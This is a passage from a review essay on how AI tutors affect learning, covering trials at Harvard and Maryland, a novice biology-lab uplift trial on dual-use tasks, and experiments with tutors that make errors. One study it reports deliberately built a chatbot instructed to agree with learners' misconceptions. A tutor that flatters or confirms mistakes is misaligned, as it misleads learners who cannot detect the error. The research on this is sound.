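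In a smaller experiment, *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) had 20 students learn how the internet and the power grid work, using ChatGPT for one subject and Google for the other, for up to ten minutes each. Experts graded the students' essays and found no clear difference between the two tools. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The students could also consult their notes while writing, so the essays partly tested how well they had collected information.

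Newcomers may be able to combine AI with a search engine. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* (2026) describes students using AI to clarify a problem and generate keywords, then using a search engine to confirm facts and check sources. Newcomers who did this would get the vocabulary from AI but still open and compare the sources themselves.

### The untested reading list

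None of these studies gave newcomers a reading list chosen by AI and then tested what they learned from it. This is a serious gap, since choosing what to read is one of the main things people want from AI when they enter a field. Fischer and colleagues chose the text themselves, and the participants in Melumad and Yun's experiments were looking for practical advice.

The available tests instead assess the list itself. In the cardiology comparison, ChatGPT-5's suggestions overlapped more with the experts' key references than the other tools' suggestions did. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found that language models' recommendations were usable after a person had screened them, but only moderately accurate. A newcomer lacks the knowledge to do that screening well. Even a list that matched the experts' references perfectly could be bad for a beginner, because specialists may choose papers that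 assume years of study, or may leave out the textbook chapter needed to understand the rest.

Researchers could give one group of newcomers a reading list made by an AI and another group a list made by a specialist, allow both groups the same time to read, and test them without AI some weeks later. The test would have to include questions about what researchers in the field disagree on and which well-known results later work has weakened, because newcomers could answer every question about the main findings correctly without knowing that anyone disputes them.

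## AI tutors in university courses: Harvard and Maryland

In a university course, the instructor has already chosen the reading, so an AI tutor only has to explain it and help students practise. In two randomized trials of tutors built for such courses, physics students at Harvard learned more from an AI tutor than from a class, but students at the University of Maryland got lower grades in classes that offered one.

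### Two physics lessons at Harvard

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from autumn 2023 with 194 students in an introductory physics course. The researchers randomly assigned some students to learn a topic in class and others to learn it in their dorm rooms with an AI tutor that ran on GPT-4, then swapped the groups the following week. One lesson covered surface tension and the other fluid flow. Students took a short test at the beginning and end of each lesson, according to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*.

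In this arrangement, called a crossover, every student learns both ways, so the comparison doesn't favor the tutor if one group happens to contain the better physicists. Differences between the topics also cancel out. Suppose students gain x more points on surface tension than on fluid flow, however they learn it, and t more points with the tutor than in class. The group that used the tutor for surface tension will gain t + x more points with the tutor than in class, and the other group will gain t − x more. The average of the two is t, the tutor's advantage. Everyone studied the same topic in the same week, so x also includes the effect of anything unusual about that week, such as an exam in another course.

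The median gain with the tutor was more than double the gain in class, and students needed less time. Students gained more with the tutor in both lessons. They also said they felt more engaged and motivated.

The class was a demanding comparison for the AI tutor because Gregory Kestin, who teaches the course, has students work on problems together while he gives feedback, and explains the material only after they have struggled with it for a while. In Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), co-author Kelly Miller called the result shocking, given that the course was already "very, very well taught".

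Kestin designed the tutor, PS2 Pal, to teach in much the same way. It used the same activities as the class and the feedback notes he had prepared for his own lesson. Its instructions were to keep each reply to a few sentences and one step of the solution, and to encourage students to try a step before seeing the answer. Kestin also supplied the correct solutions to stop the model from making up physics.

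A student calculating the extra pressure inside a soap bubble, for example, might write 2γ/r, where γ is the surface tension and r the radius. That is correct for a drop of water, but the bubble's film has two surfaces, so the answer is 4γ/r. A tutor that has the solution can compare it with the student's work, find the missing factor of two and ask how many surfaces the film has. A model without the solution might accept the wrong answer.

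The trial cannot separate the effect of the tutor from that of the setting. Students used the tutor at home, alone and at their own pace, while those in class had to keep up with the group or wait for it. A worksheet with the same problems and written solutions might have produced some of the gain, but no group had one. The tests came at the end of each lesson, so they didn't measure how long the gain lasted. In the biology trial by Olney and colleagues, about half of a tutor's advantage disappeared within two weeks. Each student also had only one lesson with PS2 Pal, which was too short for the novelty to wear off.

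Kestin would use the tutor to introduce a topic before class, as instructors do with assigned reading, and spend class time on harder problems and group work. He does not want it to replace classes. KQED reports that he thinks AI suits introductions because they require little knowledge of the individual student, whereas a human tutor can draw on what a student has already learned. When he tried PS2 Pal as a homework assistant, it seemed to help with basic problems but not advanced ones. He made these judgments in 2024 about a model that is now very outdated.

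Newer models seem to need less preparation. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor on a live video call or no tutor. The AI tutors worked from two general prompts. They decided what to teach, planned the lessons, and wrote the practice problems and answer keys themselves. Students learned about as much from the AI tutors as from the human tutors. But the GRE covers standard material that appears in many practice books, so it may be much easier for a model to teach than a specialised branch of science.

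### A study assistant at Maryland

The Harvard researchers scheduled the tutoring sessions and supervised them over Zoom, so students had little chance to ignore the tutor. At Maryland, students could choose whether to use theirs. The university had developed a chatbot called the Virtual Study Assistant, and its provost, Jennifer King Rice, wanted to know whether it worked before offering it to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the chatbot in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, in subjects from mathematics and biology to English. Rice co-authored the paper.

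The assistant ran on GPT-4o and appeared on each course's website. When a student asked a question, it searched materials the instructor had selected, such as slides and lecture transcripts, and based its answer on what it found. It answered directly by default, but instructors could choose a tutoring mode that guided students towards the answer.

Liu and colleagues grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would get the assistant. Fifteen instructors got it and fifteen taught as usual, according to Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*. The table gives the effects of access from a later version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*.

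| Outcome | Sample | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | Sections of the same course | −0.37 SD |
| Final grade | All courses | −0.29 SD (p < 0.10) |
| Pages viewed on the course site | Sections of the same course | −0.37 SD |
| Days active on the site | Sections of the same course | −0.51 SD |
| Participation on the site | Sections of the same course | −0.90 SD |

Participation means activity on the site, such as submitting assignments, taking quizzes and replying in discussions. Homework scores stayed the same or fell. The estimated loss in final grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college as for other students.

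Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant displaced other study. A student who gets an answer from the chatbot instead of looking through the slides or asking the professor misses whatever else the slides or the professor would have taught. The researchers expected some of this, since the assistant is partly meant for finding information such as deadlines. But finding information more quickly would not explain why students submitted fewer assignments and took fewer quizzes. In a survey, students who had used the assistant were also more likely than their classmates to say that they now asked their instructors fewer questions.

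But users and non-users may have differed from the start. Asking the professor fewer questions is also not a loss if the chatbot answers the rest well.

### Too few users to explain the result

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, raises a more serious problem with the displacement account. Only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had just one session. Most of the use came from one or two science courses, around exam dates. Bartanen would have expected so little use to have no measurable effect on grades.

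If the assistant affected only the students who used it, the average effect on them would have to be −0.29 / 0.15, or about −1.9 SD. That would move an average student to the bottom 3% of the class. The same calculation for participation gives −0.90 / 0.15, or −6 SD, which is implausibly large.

The number of questions also seems far too small to have displaced much study. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), an opinion piece against AI in schools, reports that the paper classified 3,460 requests. If about half of the 2,379 students had access, that is about three requests per student with access over the semester.

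The University of Maryland's own summary, *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the assistant but did not use it. This further weakens the explanation that students replaced studying with the assistant.

The assistant might still have affected students indirectly. In a passage Bartanen quotes, Liu and colleagues ask readers to consider the wider AI environment in the university and society. For example, an official chatbot on the course site may have made AI seem acceptable, leading students to have ChatGPT do their work.

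But this would need a very large change in behaviour. In Barcaui's Brazilian trial, students with ChatGPT scored 0.68 SD lower, one of the largest losses in the trials described so far. If delegating did as much damage at Maryland, the assistant would have had to lead about 43% of the students with access to start delegating (0.29 / 0.68). Many students in both groups were probably already using AI, which leaves less room for such a change. Delegating would also tend to raise homework scores, as it seems to have done among the Chinese pupils whose exam results fell, but homework scores did not rise at Maryland.

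Instructors may also have changed how they taught. They knew which group they were in, and those with the assistant received guidance on it and weekly figures on its use. An instructor who expected the assistant to handle questions might have set fewer discussions or quizzes on the site. Participation would then fall among all students, including those who never used the assistant. This explanation fits the pattern better than displacement does, but it is speculation unless the researchers compare what instructors in each group set.

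### Thirty instructors and their grades

The difference could also be partly due to chance. The trial had 2,379 students, but Liu and colleagues randomized the 30 instructors, not the students. One strict grader lowers the marks of a whole class, and with 15 instructors in each group, the group with the assistant could easily have ended up with a few more strict graders. Comparing sections of the same course removes differences between subjects but not between instructors.

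Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many individually randomized students would give the same precision:

effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of students, m is the average number per instructor, and ρ is the share of grade variation that lies between instructors' classes. At Maryland, m was about 79. If ρ were 0.2, the effective sample would be 2,379 / (1 + 78 × 0.2), or about 143 students, fewer than took part at Middlebury.

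The value of 0.2 is an illustration, but the published result for all courses suggests similar precision. A p-value between 0.05 and 0.10 for an effect of −0.29 SD implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 SD to zero or slightly above. The estimate for sections of the same course is larger and clearer, but it uses data from only some of the 30 instructors.

Participation may depend even more on who taught the class, because instructors decide how much there is to do on the site. If one instructor gives a weekly quiz online and another gives it on paper, the first class will record far more participation, even if both classes work equally hard.

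Some instructors may also have left the trial. EDUCAUSE's *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think*, which describes a conference session by Maryland staff, mentions more than 40 instructors and 3,000 students. These larger numbers may include instructors who signed up but never took part, since the University of Maryland's *AI Pilot Research Study* assigned volunteers only if their course had at least two. But if instructors left after random assignment, those who remained in the two groups may have differed from the start.

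Even a real drop in grades might not mean that students learned less. A final grade usually reflects more than what a student knows, because it combines exams with homework, which students can do with AI, and sometimes with credit for participation. Suppose online activities count for 10% of the grade and a student skips 30% of them. The student loses 3 points out of 100. If grades have an SD of 10 points, that is a drop of 0.3 SD, about as large as the one at Maryland, even if the student knows just as much. The drop in grades could therefore largely reflect the drop in participation.

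Grades can also fail to show a loss in learning, because an instructor who grades on a curve gives roughly the same marks each semester, however much the class has learned. A shared exam, marked by people who did not know which students had the assistant, would avoid both problems.

Strict grading less easily explains why students whose parents had not been to college lost more, since they often sat in the same classes as other students. It could still explain the difference, because it may hurt weaker students more than strong ones. Liu and colleagues otherwise found little evidence that the effects differed between groups.

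Rice has been cautious too. She said in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) that the study had produced no clear findings, and the university was still holding back the wider release. The later version of the paper is also worded more carefully. Its title refers to "access" to a tutor instead of "AI tutoring", and its abstract says a tutor may "reduce" engagement with existing learning activities, where the first version said "displace".

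### Required lessons and optional access

| | Harvard | Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Subject | Introductory physics | Many, from mathematics to English |
| Duration | One lesson with the tutor | One semester |
| Use | Scheduled and supervised | Optional, and about 15% tried it |
| Style of help | One step at a time | Direct answers in most classes |
| Alternative | An active-learning class | The course without the assistant |
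| Outcome | Short test after the lesson | Final course grade |
| Result | Median gain more than doubled | Grades 0.29 to 0.37 SD lower |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kestin and colleagues measured what students learned when they used a tutor for a whole lesson, while Liu and colleagues measured what happened when a university put a chatbot on a course site. The Harvard result supports assigning a lesson with a well-prepared tutor, but it gives no reason to expect that students will seek one out. At Maryland, most students ignored the chatbot, even though it was free and could draw on the course material.

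Students who did use the Maryland assistant rarely used it as a tutor. Of the requests that Liu and colleagues classified, 73.8% asked for information, explanations or solutions, and 11.3% concerned practice or preparing for tests. Only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. PS2 Pal helped students while they solved problems, so it could respond to their steps. The Maryland assistant's tutoring mode could have worked more like this, but only two instructors had it on at the end of the semester.

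The trials also differed in subject, length, comparison and outcome, any of which could have affected the results, so the difference between them can't be attributed to supervision or to holding back answers. Students might have ignored PS2 Pal if it had been an optional link, and they might have learned well from the Maryland assistant in a scheduled lesson. A university could separate these explanations by randomly assigning sections of one course to scheduled lessons with a tutor, optional access to the same tutor or neither, and giving them all the same final exam without AI.

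Other course trials don't settle the matter. *Interact More, Learn More* tested a tutor in an introductory marketing course. Like Maryland's, the tutor drew its answers from a collection of documents. Students with the tutor did no better or worse than those with ordinary teaching, and heavier users did no better than lighter users. The Berlin trial by Fischer and colleagues found a benefit, but in a single scheduled session, like Harvard's.

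Like the Maryland students, a newcomer working alone has nobody to schedule lessons or check that they happen. But someone who has chosen to learn a new science may be more willing to use a tutor than a student who needs the course for a degree. The newcomer also has no grade to protect and no instructor to ask instead, so the Maryland figures may be a poor guide to how much newcomers would use a tutor.

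Teachers may be able to increase use by assigning the work. Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied Goblins, a website where an AI tutor helps pupils with mathematics problems chosen by their teachers. About 6,000 pupils in Arizona had access to it in the 2025–26 school year. Barshay reports that half of them solved at least two problems a week. A common rule of thumb is that only about 5% of students use educational software as intended. The pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. But only 6% used it for half an hour a week, a more usual recommendation for such software. The study was not randomized, so motivation may explain the difference in scores.

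## Beginners in a biology laboratory

Newcomers to biology have to learn manual skills as well as reading and reasoning, and an AI can advise them on the manual work but cannot do it for them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report a randomized trial, run by the research nonprofit Active Site, in which 153 beginners worked in a laboratory over the summer of 2025. Those who had language models were no more likely to finish the main series of tasks than those who had only the internet, although the models may have helped with parts of it.

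The researchers wanted to know whether AI could help untrained people learn skills that might be misused, so they chose tasks that resemble parts of virology. These techniques are also common in ordinary molecular biology.

### Eight weeks at the bench

Most of the participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological sciences, so many were new to the laboratory but not to the subject. None had more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. After four hours of training in how to use language models, 77 randomly chosen participants got access to models and the internet, and the other 76 got only the internet. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added about two weeks before the end. They ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, so blocked answers probably don't explain the result.

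The instructions gave only the goal of each task. Participants had to work out the method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring very small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
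| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Four people with access to AI models and five without completed all three core tasks (P = 0.759).

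The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where P was 0.059. This value is from a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without (P = 0.025). But this comparison excludes 25 people who had been randomly assigned, so the remaining groups may differ in other ways. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average.

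Part of this lead carried over into virus production because people had to succeed with the cells before they could start that task. Among those who succeeded, about 26% of people with models and 21% of people without them went on to produce the virus.

### What nine successes can show

Only nine people finished, so the trial could detect only a large benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut completion by three quarters or more than doubled it. Five people in the internet group finished, and 13 people with models (17%) would have had to finish for the difference to pass the usual threshold of P = 0.05.

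Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, they estimate they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. So the results make a jump to 40% very unlikely, but they are consistent with a modest benefit, no benefit or some harm.

One or two lucky participants could have changed the result, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The successes were also concentrated in a few people. In the internet group, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. If the two outcomes were independent, only about 2% would have managed both, but 6.6% did. The comparison may therefore depend on which group happened to include more unusually able people.

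The low completion rate is more certain than the difference between the groups. Four of the 77 people succeeded, so the true rate for beginners like these with models from mid-2025 was probably below 13%. Specialists had expected much higher rates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 forecasters and experts before the results were known. The median forecast was 27% with models and 12% without. The 17 virologists were the furthest off, at 40% and 30%, perhaps because experts forget how hard their own techniques are to learn.

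### Pooling the tasks

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They assumed that AI has broadly similar effects on different tasks, so data from tasks with many successes helped them estimate the effect on tasks with few. They also accounted for differences in participants' ability.

Under the model, access to AI makes a beginner an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For a beginner with a 20% chance of success using the internet, the estimated chance with AI is 28%, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The estimated probability that AI improves the chance of success is 85.5%.

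For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate is 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because it also uses the other results, where people with AI mostly did better. That is reasonable if the effects are similar, but the researchers chose this analysis after the main one proved uninformative.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so one able person can put a group ahead at several steps. Still, the results suggest that AI helped people get started and get further, even if it did not help more of them finish.

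### Better answers on screen

The same generation of models helped beginners much more when they worked at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices using models with novices using only the internet on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Overall accuracy was about 5% without models and more than 17% with them. On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 5% for those without and 22% for experts using the internet.

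Novices' accuracy rose about three and a half times with models. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a later review, repeats the phrase. The study also had few participants. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between the two conditions, and 47 people who could program did the longer computer tasks.

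These scores measure how well novices did with the models' help. Nobody tested them afterwards without the models, so the scores do not show what they had learned. The models often did better alone, scoring 49% and 61% on two of the tests, while novices using them scored 25% and 42%. People who deferred more to the models also tended to score higher. Someone who only wanted a good score would often have done best by handing the whole question to a model.

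The novices were poor judges of whether their answers were correct. When they reported being completely certain, those with models were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without models.

A novice can also largely delegate writing a laboratory plan to an AI model, but still has to carry the plan out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as non-experts with the internet alone.

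The Active Site participants could also use AI models throughout, so their results don't show how competent they would be without AI. But they had to do the physical work themselves, which makes their results better evidence of practical skill than answers on a screen.

### Why good answers may not help at the bench

The trial measured who succeeded, how far people got and how they used the models. It did not test why the models helped so little, so the explanations below are inferences.

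Manual skill is the most obvious gap in what an AI tutor can teach, since a correct description of how to handle a small volume of liquid does not give a beginner a steady hand. Much of what experienced biologists know is also unwritten. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* describes how people learn these details by watching someone else and then teach the next person. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues infer that demonstrations may convey such knowledge better than text.

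But the results for individual tasks only partly fit this explanation. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on judging by eye and careful technique. Yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it, and AI seemed to help most with this task. Assembling DNA starts with computer work, where a language model should be useful, but people with models did slightly worse at it.

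*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, helps to explain that. It examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks of the participants who had models. The original analysis had counted 56 of them as choosing the right materials for the DNA task, but many had requested several materials, including wrong ones. Their notebooks showed that only 29 used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Because only 12 of the 56 succeeded, the original count had made it seem that most failed at the manual part.

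So the success rate in the manual part may have been as high as 12 out of 29 (41%) instead of 12 out of 56 (21%). Many people failed after following wrong advice from a model on a question they could have settled on screen. The 41% may be too optimistic for those who chose badly, since people who chose well may also have been better with their hands. The reanalysis leaves out the internet group, so it can't show whether the models misled people more often than websites did.

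Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to notice wrong advice or to ask a better question. Participants with AI models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but their requests were correct about equally often. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Students without AI at Middlebury also overestimated how much it would have helped them.

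Participants sent an average of 23 messages a day to the models, but heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed with the cells. By contrast, AISI reports that novices in its internal studies who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but it gives no figures. Neither finding shows cause and effect, because people chose how much to use the models. Skill in questioning an AI may matter more than the number of questions, but the trial did not measure that skill directly.

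Beginners also have to decide what deserves attention. A written test question usually gives the relevant facts and little else, but someone at the bench has to notice that something looks wrong before asking about it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) similarly points out that tests built from images in scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of everyday work.

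Even much stronger models have difficulty with this. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to the point of a decision and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. A laboratory's choice is not always the only good one, so this score may understate their ability. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. An experienced biologist working with an agent could supply such a hint, but a beginner usually could not.

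Trained researchers also seem to get less help from AI in the laboratory than elsewhere. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found this, even though researchers use AI heavily. Inexperience is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### No repeat with stronger models

No comparable hands-on trial with stronger models seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although AI developers may have run unpublished tests. The models in the Active Site trial are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find a larger benefit. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from testing the models, and good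 test results also led people to expect too much of the 2025 models.

Such trials are slow compared with the development of AI. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, that four frontier models came out while the trial was running. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Righetti proposes running such a trial every six months, and Active Site plans to repeat its own. After the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues learned the 2025 results, their median prediction was that 7% of beginners with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030.

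## Tutors that make mistakes or agree too readily

Some beginners in the biology laboratory trial followed a model's wrong advice about materials and didn't notice the error. The trial was not designed to study such mistakes, but two smaller experiments were. In one, researchers planted factual errors in a tutor's answers, and in the other, they built a tutor that endorsed the learners' misconceptions.

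### Errors planted in a statistics tutor

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for people learning introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, college students and other adults, worked through practice problems on a site resembling an online course. They could ask the chatbot for help or use an online textbook and search engines. A button under each of the chatbot's answers let them report a problem, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

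According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had about a 15% chance of reporting chatbot errors. Those who encountered errors solved 25% to 30% of the affected practice problems, compared with 60% to 66% for learners whose chatbot made none.

The experiment did not assign conditions fully at random, but the groups would have to differ greatly in ability to explain a gap of about 35 percentage points. The practice scores measure how people did while using the chatbot, so they don't show how long a false belief lasts, and some people may simply have copied a wrong method. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered people's confidence in their own ability, perhaps because they blamed themselves for the wrong answers.

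Many participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with something they already knew. Suppose a chatbot says that a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the treatment has no effect. This is a common mistake. A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this extreme if the treatment has no effect. A learner who has never heard of p-values knows nothing that conflicts with the chatbot's answer, and one who already holds the misconception sees it confirmed. Only someone who knows the correct definition, and so had little need to ask, will notice the error.

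If a beginner already understands a fifth of the material and the tutor's errors are spread evenly across it, checking answers against what they already know will catch at most about a fifth of the errors, however careful they are. Looking answers up in the textbook would catch more, but people have to suspect an error before they look.

Other participants assumed the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them. Tiffany Li told Stevens News that chatbots seem competent because their answers are confident and eloquent. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors.

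People with little experience of chatbots and those whose first language was not English were less likely to report the errors. The errors lowered practice scores most among women and people who knew less statistics. It is unclear why women's scores fell further than men's.

Li suggests that students not use chatbots when they first meet a concept, but only later, perhaps for exam revision. Kestin, who had given his AI physics tutor at Harvard the correct solutions, recommended nearly the opposite. The two recommendations are compatible if a teacher has checked the material the tutor works from, but a newcomer studying alone usually can't arrange that.

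Learners may not draw the right lesson even from an error they notice. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer-science students usually played down a tutor's mistakes, whether they thought the tutor was a human or an AI. One student described what a piece of code did and got it backwards, but the AI tutor marked the description as correct. The student noticed the tutor's mistake only after seeing the model answers, and attributed it to AI having a poor memory. The students reported only ten tutor mistakes, five for each kind of tutor, so the comparison between human and AI tutors is weak.

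### Shorter answers and constant warnings

In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tried two changes to the chatbot's style. One version gave shorter answers, and another always said it was uncertain.

Shorter answers helped people spot errors of logic, presumably because the argument was easier to follow. But they did not lead people to use other sources more, so they would be less helpful to someone who needs the textbook to discover that a fact is wrong.

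The constant expressions of uncertainty made people less likely to adopt wrong answers but had mixed effects on learning. One problem is that a warning on every answer doesn't help a learner decide which ones to check. Suppose 10 of a tutor's 100 answers are wrong. If all 100 carry a warning, each still has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the tutor instead puts warnings on 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones, the learner has only 17 answers to check, and each has a 47% chance of being wrong.

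Learners who distrust every answer may also stop using the chatbot without replacing it with anything better. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make warnings more credible and keep people learning when they stop using the chatbot.

### A tutor that endorses misconceptions

A tutor can also mislead learners by agreeing with their mistakes. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Invisible Saboteurs*. They gave 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning two faulty programs each to repair. One program was meant to predict who had a high income, the other to rate wine. Each contained four conceptual mistakes, such as training on data in which one group outnumbered the other by ten to one without correcting for the imbalance.

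Each student repaired two programs, one with a chatbot that tended to agree and one with a chatbot that tended to correct. Bo and colleagues varied the order and which chatbot went with which program, so that neither chatbot always got the easier task. Students had 10 to 15 minutes for each program and didn't know that the chatbots differed.

Both chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and worked in two steps. First, a model that could see the solutions read the student's question and listed any misconceptions it seemed to contain. A second model then received that list, the conversation and the code, and wrote the reply. This second model had instructions to be sycophantic in the agreeing chatbot, but no extra instructions in the correcting chatbot, because the list alone was enough to make it correct the student's misconceptions.

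On 80 questions containing misconceptions, an AI judge found the agreeing chatbot's answer more accurate than the other chatbot's 23% of the time and less accurate 68% of the time. The agreeing chatbot was not simply a weaker model, since the two did not differ significantly on 80 open questions, such as what a setting controls, and scored about equally on general tests of computer science.

| Outcome | Agreeing chatbot | Correcting chatbot |
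|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the program's predictions, as a share of the possible gain | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Share of the work spent in overreliance | 47% | 3% |
| Beliefs that were wrong at the start | No significant change | Moved towards the truth |

In the first row, 0% means no better than the faulty program, and 100% means as good as a version with all four mistakes repaired. The underlying score penalises both false alarms and missed cases. If the faulty program scored 0.50 and the repaired one 0.70, students would have reached about 0.60 on average with the correcting chatbot and 0.51 with the agreeing one. The gain with the agreeing chatbot was too small to distinguish from zero.

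Bo and colleagues counted a stretch of work as overreliance if a student asked a question based on a misconception, got a reply that confirmed it, and then wrongly acted on that reply. Students asked such questions about equally often with both chatbots and relied on the advice to a similar degree, but the advice itself differed. One student received an enthusiastic reply with irrelevant code, took it as a sign of being on the right track, and spent several exchanges trying to make the code run.

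Bo and colleagues measured students' beliefs by having them rate 12 statements about each program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), before and after using the chatbot. The correcting chatbot made students surer of things that were true, but it did not significantly increase the number of statements they got right.

The effect on confidence also depended on experience with AI. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the agreeing chatbot left infrequent users about 22 points behind on the rating scale, compared with about 4 points for frequent users. Li and colleagues also found that people with more chatbot experience reported more errors. In both studies, though, experienced users may have differed from others in other ways.

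Correction did not always work either. One student thought a program could not be overfitting, or learning the quirks of its training data, because it used only six variables. When the correcting chatbot said the program was overfitting, the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as less reliable because of it. Beginners who check answers against their own knowledge can therefore reject right answers as well as accept wrong ones.

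Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) did not recognise the sycophancy. When asked to compare the two chatbots, 12 said they had noticed no difference and five mentioned something else, such as tone or formatting. Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, although they felt that the correcting one offered more alternatives and improved the program more. Some thought they had done worse with the agreeing chatbot because they had asked it poor questions.

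The experiment shows that agreement can do harm, but it probably exaggerates the harm an ordinary chatbot does. One chatbot was instructed to agree, while the other had unusually good information about the student's mistakes. Bo and colleagues also told students to start from their own hypotheses, which brought out misconceptions that an open question might not have revealed. The sample was small and came from one university, and results varied widely between students. Students used each chatbot for only about 15 minutes, so some might have noticed the agreement later. Nobody tested them again after the session.

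### How often tutors are wrong in use

Studies that plant errors can't measure how often tutors make mistakes on their own. Several audits published in 2025 and 2026 counted mistakes in answers to real students. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with 35 chatbots that teachers in higher education had set up for others, mostly students. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) examined recordings of German schoolchildren learning to program. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) checked feedback on a practice statistics exam at the University of Munich. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (the LearnLM Team at Google and the learning platform Eedi, 2025) reviewed messages that a model had drafted for pupils learning mathematics in the UK.

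| Audit | Model | Period | Share containing a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM Team and Eedi | LearnLM | May–June 2025 | 0.1% of 3,617 messages |
| Herklotz and colleagues | GPT-4 | January 2024 | 7.0% of 2,389 feedback texts |
| Liu, Xiao and colleagues | Mostly Claude models | February 2025–July 2026 | 10.1% of 900 conversations |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, by voice | December 2025 | 17.0% of 1,170 replies |

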